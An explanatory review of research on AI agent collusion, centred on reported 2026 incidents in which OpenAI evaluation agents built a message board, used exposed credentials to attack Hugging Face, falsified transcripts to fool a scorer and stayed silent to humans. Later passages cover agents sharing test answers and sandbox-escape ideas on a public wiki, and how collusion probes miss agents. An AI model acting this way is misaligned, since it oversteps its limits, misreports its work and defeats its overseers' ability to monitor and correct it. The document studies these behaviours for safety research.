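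It can be hard to tell coordination from a common cause, as the spread of personal mailboxes shows. As the board became crowded, an agent created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea. Other agents saw this second mailbox and began to make their own, and at least one of them wrote that it was copying the convention. Instances of one model had reached the same solution both separately and by imitation, and nobody could have told the two apart from the finished mailboxes alone.

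On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Several agents responded by digitally signing their messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could not benefit the agent that ran them. For example, to learn how scoring worked, the group needed information from an agent that had already submitted its answer and shut down. Other experiments could leave an agent unable to finish its task. One agent volunteered for such a test, announced that it was starting, and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents on the board expressed growing concern and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test.

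The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One recruit had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had already lost its chance of a valid score and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The recruit seems to have gone ahead with the experiment.

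Agents sometimes described such acts as altruistic, but many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had seen its flag improperly, because it expected the scorer to detect this and fail it. One poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early for the group's benefit, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

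Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 of a pass on average, and the others gain three. It would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass only 1/150 as much as its own. An agent with a 90% chance of passing would volunteer only if it valued another's pass at least 30% as much as its own. The experiments therefore show that the agents gave some weight to their peers' success, but that weight may have been small.

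The agent that had first proposed collecting information about the scorer weighed a similar tradeoff but chose differently. As its deadline approached, it judged that its planned experiment might make it fail and would add little to what the group knew, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Most of the help required much less of the agents who gave it. Agents posted discoveries they couldn't use in their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as they ran out of budget. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and noticed no agents that took from the group without contributing.

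This differs from the truce between Christiano's cookie thieves, in which each holds back only as long as the other does. It also shows that copies can have a reason to cooperate even when each wants a high score on its own tasks. One agent's pass in ExploitGym took nothing from another's, unlike a win in chess, and a method of cheating that worked on every task would have helped them all.

### Reasons for joining the attack

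The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. Early the next morning, that agent showed that it could use the site to obtain data it had no right to see. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%.

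Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
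| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find something that would help them pass, and fewer joined out of concern for other agents. The memorable messages about sacrifice therefore do not reflect why the typical agent joined.

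The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. In a smaller check of 10 to 30 transcripts, they often stated that what they or others were doing was not intended, and the investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it"; an agent working alone could not have given the second reason.

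### Refusals and silence

A few agents held back. One noticed that another agent was probably uploading malicious material to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and decided to stay away. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it wasn't authorized to use.

In another case, the group itself imposed the restraint. An agent discovered that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and it considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It first posted on the board to ask for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected to deceiving a person was the same one that had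 found the Hugging Face credentials and accepted breaking into a company's servers.

None of the agents told a human what was happening. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. The agents said, for example, that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but none looked for a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

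This counts against Drexler's idea that large numbers make collusion fragile because any member can defect. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either the agents were far less likely than that to report, or their decisions were not independent, as one would expect when 95% of them were instances of one model. The incident does not show what they would have done if their instructions had named someone to contact.

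### Hiding from an imagined scorer

Many of the agents wanted to change their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in doing so, and around half did under a looser definition. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a false record of some action. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests of whether such a change would work. They also looked for cases of an agent removing evidence of its earlier actions, and found none.

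Whenever an agent explained why it wanted to alter its transcript, it wrote about the scorer, not about people. The agents often discussed avoiding automatic security checks but seldom mentioned hiding from humans, and then only weakly. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where agents gave harmful material bland, misleading descriptions. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had tried to disguise their chain of thought, which is one reason so much is known about their motives.

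This should reassure an overseer only slightly. Incident investigators rely on the same transcripts that the agents hoped to falsify for the scorer, so a successful change would mislead the investigators as well as the scorer. More careful alterations would also be harder to find, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

### Readable messages in an unexpected place

The messages were abbreviated and full of technical names, but they were not in code. The founder's first post named its task, stated the problem and asked for ideas. The investigators often needed to know what an agent had been working on before they could follow a message, but other agents seemed to understand at once, even when a message appeared to contain too little information. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may share enough context to fill in the gaps.

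The messages were secret mainly because of where they were, and OpenAI had already seen agents use similar message boards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations and moved to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the old messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs.

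### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as Wijk and colleagues. It is shorter than the independent investigation, at 37 pages to 91 (Fortune, 2026), but covers a longer period. At the Black Hat security conference in August, the company traced the origins of the attack to 7 May, when it was testing an unreleased model internally (Forlini, 2026). Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in separate experiments found one another and built on each other's work over roughly two months. They also restored their message board after engineers shut it down.

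CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on OpenAI's technical report, reports that the company concluded it had failed at alignment as much as at security. The technical report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, lists reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend, as a common problem in both training and evaluation. It also lists as a lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. An agent that gave up easily would have abandoned an impossible task long before it found the board.

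A news article, *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), reports a more specific finding from OpenAI, that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. An OpenAI researcher similarly told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

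If this account is right, erasing the board in July could not have solved the problem, because the tendency to look for other agents was trained into the model's weights and every new instance would have it. The agents quickly started again, and the founder worked out for itself that it could leave messages, not knowing that other agents had opened a smaller board a few hours earlier. Both facts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because agents facing the same impossible tasks with the same service available might have rediscovered that they could leave messages without any such training.

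The explanation also affects what the incident reveals about models' propensity to coordinate. Nobody asked the agents to coordinate in July, but OpenAI may have rewarded them for it in May and June. If so, their behaviour reflects how this particular model was trained and is weaker evidence of what other models would do. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* warned that cooperation learned in training could carry over to purposes nobody approved, and this would be a real example. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

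### Six days with the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company to investigate seven questions, including what the agents had done, what they had reasoned and whether they had concealed anything. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the published "thoughts" are paraphrases. The investigators say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

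The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits that they value at about $400,000. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The investigators' findings depended heavily on which data they had. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They received most of the rest on their third visit, and only then learned that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. To check whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and found the likely author of all but one. With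 a sample of that size, up to about 5% of the messages could still have come from agents whose transcripts the investigators never saw.

No one could read all this material in six days, so the investigators had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These instances made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One instance's summary did not make clear that an agent had tried to deceive Hugging Face. Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, although they found no specific evidence of this.

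These problems affect some findings more than others. Simple text-matching programs counted the messages, so Sol's judgement had little influence on that number. The figure of 700 attackers and the finding that agents almost never reasoned about hiding from people both depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts. Sol's habit of seeing events from the agents' side would tend to make them look less deceptive than they were, so the claim that they rarely tried to fool humans is among the less secure findings.

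### Thousands of posts on a public wiki

On 4 September, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). They had found that agents were using DSEwiki, a German site that anyone could read, to help each other with a test. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had chosen themselves. Besides test answers, they shared ideas for getting around their restrictions and impersonating the site's moderators.

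Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a test of hacking ability, while Willison described a test of web research. Later findings by other researchers fit Willison's description better. According to Fortune (2026), agents that seem to have belonged to the same group exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

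The posts average about five per name, compared with about 53 messages per agent on the ExploitGym board. Agents on the wiki may have been less involved, but a name may not correspond to one agent, since an agent can change its name and two can choose the same one. Wijk and colleagues could trace names to individual transcripts, which a public wiki doesn't contain. The posts also show what agents told each other but not their private reasoning or instructions, so it is much harder to tell whether they knew they were breaking a rule.

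Even the agents' origin is less certain than in the July incident. Ars Technica calls them "self-identifying" OpenAI agents, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says only that people believe they were OpenAI's. However, several researchers had told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July incident had been improvising several kinds of message boards since at least May.

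The wiki fits poorly with definitions of collusion that require secrecy, since anyone with a web browser could have read it. The agents' use of it still counts as collusion under the definition used here, because they got answers in a way that undermined a test meant to measure what each could do. It was covert only in that the people responsible for the agents were unlikely to look at an obscure German wiki.

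It is also unclear how thousands of instances came to use the same site. Their searches may have led them to it, later instances may have found earlier posts and replied, or training may have given them a shared habit of trying such sites. The posts alone can't show which happened, because all three would leave the same record.

Volunteers soon found more sites. Fortune reports that agents edited one of them, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, nearly 30 times from May to July to pass links to one another. Axios reports that the discoveries have added to concern about how little the leading AI companies disclose about serious incidents. In September, outsiders were still finding traces of activity that had begun in May.

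### Evidence without a control group

Both incidents involved far more agents than any of the experiments, and nobody had arranged for the agents to find each other. In July, the agents set up the channel and chose their partners. OpenAI unintentionally gave them a motive by assigning them impossible tasks. The July incident is therefore strong evidence that agents under these conditions will coordinate against their instructions on a large scale.

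The incident is much weaker evidence about which conditions mattered. The agents had impossible tasks, days to work, a persistent model, reduced safeguards and a shared service they could misuse. No comparable group lacked just one of these conditions. Most of the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators came from agents that had used the board, and many of those agents had been looking for a way to cheat before they found it. More than 90% of the established members joined the attack, but nobody knows how many similar agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board.

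The timing is weak evidence that the shared discovery drew agents into the attack. Many had been on the board for hours without joining, and they joined soon after one of them showed that the attack could work. But they also received assignments and saw their peers' example on the board, and the investigators cannot separate these influences. And they cannot rerun the events with one condition changed, because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. In Rose and colleagues' simulation, agents hardly ever posted a solution, so the behaviour evidently depends on conditions that are hard to reproduce.

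The investigators also could not tell how much the coordination had advanced the agents' goals and how much it had distracted them. An agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments, and Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could have matched some of the group's achievements. But by 13 July the group had not found the general method of fooling the scorer that it was looking for. Many agents, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

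Clark expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. The two incidents fit that prediction but can't establish it, since both apparently involved one developer's agents over the same few months. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents, so the cause is less likely to lie entirely with OpenAI. Showing a trend would still require counting how often models of different ability create such systems under similar conditions.

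Coordination is also more likely to become known when it is easy to notice. These agents wrote thousands of messages in ordinary words and left them where others could find them. Both known cases involved readable text, but this is poor evidence that agents seldom use codes, because a coded exchange would have been less likely to be discovered. Agents that approved each other's bad work without discussing it would have left no messages to find.

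## How far the research meets the marks of a paradigm

Research on AI collusion meets some of the five marks of a paradigm better than others. Several groups now reuse and correct one another's tests, but they still disagree about what counts as collusion.

### Definitions that disagree about cases

Four studies, one of which uses the word in two ways, show how far apart the definitions are:

| Study | What counts as collusion | What makes no difference |
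|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Agents coordinate in ways that depart from the designer's rules, secretly if they disguise the channel | Whether anyone loses by it |
| Luo and colleagues | Two agents both accept each other's work without the required log | Whether they agreed to do so |
| Nakamura and colleagues | A sub-group's choices leave the joint score short by a set amount | Whether the agents meant it or broke a rule |
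| Nakamura and colleagues, "hidden collusion" | A pair with a private channel gains an advantage while its messages look harmless | Whether the pair sought the advantage |
| Mohsin and Rahman | Agents with a secret brief try to steer a committee | Whether they succeed, and whether there is more than one of them |

Mohsin and Rahman count a committee with a single briefed member as a case of collusion, though most people would call that member a saboteur. Nakamura and colleagues require at least two briefed members.

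The definitions also disagree about pairs of agents. In the test by Dineen and colleagues, two agents learned to pass a confidential answer through slight differences in wording. Motwani and colleagues would count this as collusion because the sender had instructions to keep the answer confidential. By the measure of Nakamura and colleagues, it was not collusion if the designer wants the agents to maximise the team's score, because the code raised that score and so brought the pair closer to the best joint result.

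Mutual approval causes the same problem. Two reviewers who accept each other's work without the log earn more on average than two who follow the rule and reject. Luo and colleagues call this collusion because the agents broke the rule, but it is an improvement by the game's score. A designer could fix this by giving points for obedience, but the measure would then work only for designers who have put everything they want into one number.

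This matters because different kinds of results share one label. Mohsin and Rahman include the approval game in their review of earlier work under the heading "Secret collusion among LLM agents". The agents in that game had no hidden channel, and some discussed breaking the rule in a chat the researchers could read. When Mohsin and Rahman later tried their probe on records of the game, it did no better than chance. A detector trained on agents with a secret plan may well fail on agents without one, and because both cases are called collusion, this can look like a fault in the detector.

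More experiments may not settle the definition of collusion. A commenter on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* classes the ability to cooperate as a capability, and expects that even a friendly superintelligence could cooperate with other instances of itself. On that view, only the overseer's wishes separate collusion from teamwork, and measuring the agents cannot reveal what the overseer wanted. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists distinguishing collusion from legitimate cooperation as a research priority. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by writing their own rule for what counts as collusion.

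### Who built on whom

The approval game that Shi's team published in 2026 is the best example of researchers copying a particular piece of work. At least four other groups used it that year. Luo and colleagues trained agents on it, and Cahyono used it to find out what keeps the habit going. Rose and colleagues ran new games to test their probes, while Mohsin and Rahman tested theirs on games that Shi's team had released.

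A program can score the game, whereas raters in Colosseum had to judge whether a conversation sounded collusive. Luo and colleagues cut each log into stretches of 50 characters, ignoring spaces, and count the log as delivered if at least 99% of the stretches appear word for word in the partner's messages. They also kept the original task sequences, so they could compare their trained agents directly with the ten models that Shi's team had tested.

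The groups did not all use exactly the same setup. Shi's agents exchanged five rounds of messages in each episode. Cahyono cut this to two, and his main experiments used only one of the three kinds of task. Rates from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

These studies have begun to qualify one another's results. Luo and colleagues trace the behaviour to the agents' private reflections, in which nearly all agents loosened the rule before they first broke it. Cahyono deleted the reflections of pairs that had already formed the habit, and switched off the reward at the same time. The pairs still approved each other in 66% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 90% with Gemini, compared with 78%, 100% and 100% for pairs that kept their whole memory. For GPT-6-Luna, deleting the past chat instead of the reflections ended the habit completely.

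Both accounts may be right. Agents could talk themselves into the habit in private and then keep it up using the rest of their memory. The two groups used different models, so someone would have to run both tests on one model to find out. Kuhn associated modest, answerable puzzles like this with normal science.

NARCBench, the set of tests for probes, has already led to a correction. Mohsin and Rahman showed that its probe could not tell colluders from agents that had refused, and from this they drew up a list of checks for anyone testing a collusion detector.

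They also cite Kumar (2026), who found that probes for deception in a single model respond to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model then deceives. Das and colleagues (2026), also cited, warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe ranked the agents almost as well as before, but it flagged fewer of them at a fixed threshold. An overseer acts on alarms, so the drop in detections matters more than the stable ranking.

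Few researchers have copied the earliest experiments in the same way. Mohsin and Rahman credit Motwani and colleagues with the term "secret collusion", but they did not run their tests on CASE, the framework Motwani and colleagues released. Neither did Luo and colleagues or Cahyono. Karpov and Dineen did study hidden messages, but they also set their own tasks. Motwani and colleagues' 2024 paper has given the field a name and a concern, but the approval game comes closer to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar.

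Because so much of the research uses one game, researchers know a good deal about how agents treat an unworkable rule but much less about how the same agents review each other over a long period under a sensible rule.

### A scale with two fixed ends

Economists who study pricing algorithms can measure collusion on a scale that AI safety researchers lack. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. They measured the profit gain,

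G = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Suppose sellers would earn 2 under competition and 6 if they acted as a single monopolist, and they actually earn 5. The gain is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, so they have captured three-quarters of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. An economist can calculate the competitive and monopoly profits from the sellers' costs and the customers' demand before any program has set a price.

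A high gain could still mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and over the following rounds both returned towards the high price. A program that had never learned to react to its rival would not do this. The response suggests that the threat of punishment keeps prices high, much as it preserves the truce between Christiano's cookie thieves.

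The scale can also help separate attempted collusion from profitable collusion. In the metals auctions of Agrawal and colleagues, sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices and may have tried to collude, but sellers earned less than they would have under competition, with or without messages. If all 150 possible trades in a session had taken place at the competitive price of $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500 between them. At the buyers' limit of $100, they would have earned $3,000. They earned $451 with messages and $613 without, which gives gains of about −0.70 and −0.59.

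Suppose someone built the same kind of scale for code review, with zero set at the share of faults a reviewer passes when it believes a stranger wrote the code, and one set at passing every fault. A weak reviewer that passes 60% of faults by strangers and 70% of faults by copies of itself would score (70 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.25. A strong reviewer that passes 2% and 20% would score (20 − 2)/(100 − 2), or about 0.18. The weak reviewer would get the higher collusion score, although its favouritism lets through 10 extra faults in every 100, compared with 18 for the strong reviewer.

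The ends of the scale are hard to choose. Monopoly profit is the most that colluding sellers can earn together, but colluding reviewers would do better to pass only the few faults that serve their purpose than to pass every fault, which the overseer would soon notice. The zero is uncertain too, since no theory predicts how many faults an honest reviewer should catch, and the number changes with each new model.

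Researchers have found partial substitutes. In the approval game, fresh agents follow the rule and reject, which gives the experimenter a natural baseline. Cahyono chose the game after trying two simulated markets, one of them an auction like that of Agrawal and colleagues. He could not use either market because fresh agents did not compete by default, so he could not have distinguished lasting collusion from inertia. An economist can calculate the competitive price in such a market, but language models don't necessarily start at that price.

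Another possible baseline is what agents achieve when they work separately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a comparison by Anthropic in which a coordinated group of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. Such a comparison measures how much coordination helps, which is useful to an overseer, but it doesn't show whether the coordination was legitimate.

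Provoking a partner and watching its reaction transfers more easily, because it needs no scale. Luo and colleagues did something like this, as did Cahyono. Both paired agents with partners that rejected their work, and the agents' reactions differed from model to model.

Pricing research is a less reliable guide to how language models behave. Cahyono cites work in which simple pricing programs stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to the partner it trained with. His own agents depended less on their partners. When he replaced one agent in a pair with a fresh agent running on a different model and let the reward continue, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

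### From the experiments to the incidents

The two OpenAI cases are no longer the only known examples of unplanned coordination. According to Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute announced in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories with agents from other evaluation runs. This happened during security tests in which the model also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the case less serious than OpenAI's. It shows that the problem is not confined to one developer, although he suspects that both companies use similar methods to train agents to take orders from other agents.

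He also discusses a hacking group that divided an espionage campaign among Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. People coordinated the agents, so this is not a case of collusion between agents.

The table compares what experimenters supplied with what agents found for themselves:

| | Experiments | OpenAI's message board | The German wiki | UK tests of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
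| **Channel** | Researchers provided it | Agents improvised it on a service they shared | Agents used a public site | Agents used public code repositories |
| **Partner** | Researchers usually chose it | Agents found each other | Agents met on the site, but how they all came to it is unclear | Agents from other evaluation runs |
| **Motive** | A score, a secret brief or a threat | Passing a test in which many tasks were impossible | Probably passing a test | Unclear |
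| **Instruction** | Often to collude, sometimes a rule against it | To solve each task by one specified route | Unknown | Unclear |
| **Number of agents** | Two to eight in most, about 25 in the largest trials | About 1,200 | 3,700 names, which may not match the number of agents | Unclear |

The experiments mostly start with agents that already have a partner and a channel, whereas in the incidents the agents first found both themselves. Rose and colleagues came closest to testing that search when they simulated part of the July incident, but their agents hardly ever shared a solution.

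GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can do very well on a test that has little bearing on what it does elsewhere. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, a pair of Sol agents learned a private code almost perfectly. Sol also took part in the July attack, where the agents wrote to each other in readable text. They didn't need a code because no monitor was blocking their messages. If OpenAI had started blocking them, the test result might have become much more relevant.

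The approval game resembles the incident more closely. Luo and colleagues open their paper with the Hugging Face attack and present the game as a far simpler setting for the same pattern. In both cases, many agents could not meet a requirement and also succeed at their task, and nobody told them to work together. In Cahyono's tests, mutual approval stopped once agents could follow the rule. This fits Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

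However, Luo and colleagues drew this comparison after the event, and two agents skipping a check is very different from 700 agents attacking another company. To show a link, researchers would have to rank several models by how readily they approve each other's work in the game, then test whether that ranking predicts which models seek out other agents when stuck on an impossible task. No one has yet reported such a test.

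There is better evidence about the cause of a different kind of collusion. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Removing a suspected cause is much more convincing than noticing a resemblance, though it explains only what the models did in a simulation.

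### Funders, developers and evaluators

Interest in the subject was growing well before the July incident. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say multi-agent security was introduced at a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, listed collusion as one of three main ways groups of agents can fail, along with conflict and miscoordination.

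Funders have since taken an interest. Open Philanthropy (2025), a major funder of AI safety research, included messages between models in one of its favourite topics in a call covering 21 research areas. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites applications on multi-agent security year-round.

The largest sum came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million. The other partners include Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* caps grants at $1 million for large projects and $300,000 for small ones.

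Schmidt Sciences' funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes the lack of realistic and reproducible testbeds as the first major bottleneck, on the grounds that researchers can hardly compare their results without them. It also asks for methods to detect collusion, including collusion through hidden messages. The funders therefore recognise the need for shared tests, but funding a testbed does not guarantee that other groups will adopt it.

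The call excludes simple auctions and other toy systems unless applicants can explain how their results would extend to realistic agents. It also excludes solutions that depend on one party controlling all the agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later all belonged to OpenAI, which could have used such a solution. The second exclusion may still be sensible, because OpenAI has its own reasons to pay for that work, while nobody is clearly responsible for agents with different owners.

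Developers have published few tests of their own. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that system cards, developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks, contained almost no multi-agent evaluations. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. He argues that reproducing a worrying group behaviour in a single agent doesn't reveal how a large group would develop. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for evaluations that cover collusion and for a way to report incidents before they grow.

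The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants answered after any serious incident. They include whether instances of a model colluded, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. If investigators asked the same questions every time and agreed on what counts as collusion, they could eventually compare incidents across companies.

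Wijk and colleagues answered the question about collusion in the July case but not the question about training. METR also wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and test the effect of removing parts of the training data. For the July case, OpenAI would first have to restore the research model it deactivated.

### The early focus on hidden messages

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals shows how a broad worry could lead to a narrow research topic. One of its stated concerns was that models might communicate with each other to coordinate violations of their developers' rules. But proposals in that area had to include work on encoded reasoning, in which a model's text carries information that a human reader would not see, so a study only of agents plotting in plain English would not have qualified.

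There were good reasons to start with codes, mainly that cryptography already offered definitions and measures. Open Philanthropy called the dangers it had in mind mostly theoretical, and the examples it could cite were of models learning to send coded messages. It also thought that researchers had neglected encoded reasoning, which it considered riskier and easier to prevent than other kinds of misleading reasoning.

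This work has influenced later research on other detection methods. Mohsin and Rahman argue for looking inside the models, citing the proof that undetectable messages are possible. Codes may also become more common. Anderson warns that agents could learn to hide their cooperation if developers train them against a monitor that penalises it. Training that rewards short messages could make their communication harder to read even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

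A critic could answer that researchers had studied the part of the problem they already had measures for. On this view, the early work prepared overseers to look for hidden messages, but the known incidents involved readable messages in places that nobody was watching, and the approval game needs no messages at all.

How fair this criticism is depends on what else researchers could have done at the time. They could have measured, without any cryptography, how often a model lets faults through in work it believes a copy of itself wrote. The approval game would have been harder to run. An agent gains by accepting unseen work only if its partner is right more than half the time. Agents that often failed their tasks would therefore have had little incentive to break the rule, so a test on the weaker models of 2024 might have found nothing.

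Open Philanthropy was also open to research on topics other than hidden messages. In the same call, it favoured tests of whether oversight holds up when AI systems try to defeat it, and it mentioned work by Motwani and colleagues on whether models can settle on the same choice without communicating. The call alone cannot show that research on hidden messages took money or researchers away from these topics.

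The case for starting with codes is therefore strong for 2023 and 2024 but weaker for 2025. By then, agents were capable enough for researchers to study open agreements in markets, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had set out a much broader range of dangers.

### Whether the incidents would have started this research

The first papers on AI collusion, the 2025 report, the first version of Colosseum and the $10 million call all came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not start the research. It is harder to say whether it would have done so if nobody had begun earlier.

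The speed of the response suggests that the incident would have prompted some research on its own. METR published its proposal for investigations soon after OpenAI's admission. Wijk and colleagues then studied the agents' behaviour from transcripts, without needing a collusion testbed. The incident has also influenced experiments, since Rose and colleagues tried to simulate it and Luo and colleagues used it to explain why their work matters.

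Anderson writes that all of the recent incidents were anticipated, and cites warnings in two reports, one by Hammond and colleagues and one by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. His employer published one of them. The reports described groups of agents developing dangerous aims or abilities together, but they covered so many dangers that some were likely to come true. They did not predict which models would coordinate or when, and they did not prevent the attack.

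Controlled experiments have a comparison group, which the incident lacked. If the incidents had come first, researchers would probably have begun with case studies and added controlled tests later, once they had some idea what to vary.

The number of papers published since July can't settle the question, because more capable agents and new funding arrived at about the same time. The applications to the $10 million fund would be more informative. They closed on 8 August, three days after OpenAI described the agents' message boards at the Black Hat conference, so many applicants had probably planned their projects before those details were public. If a good share of them proposed to study how agents find one another without help, researchers were interested in that question before the incident made it well known.
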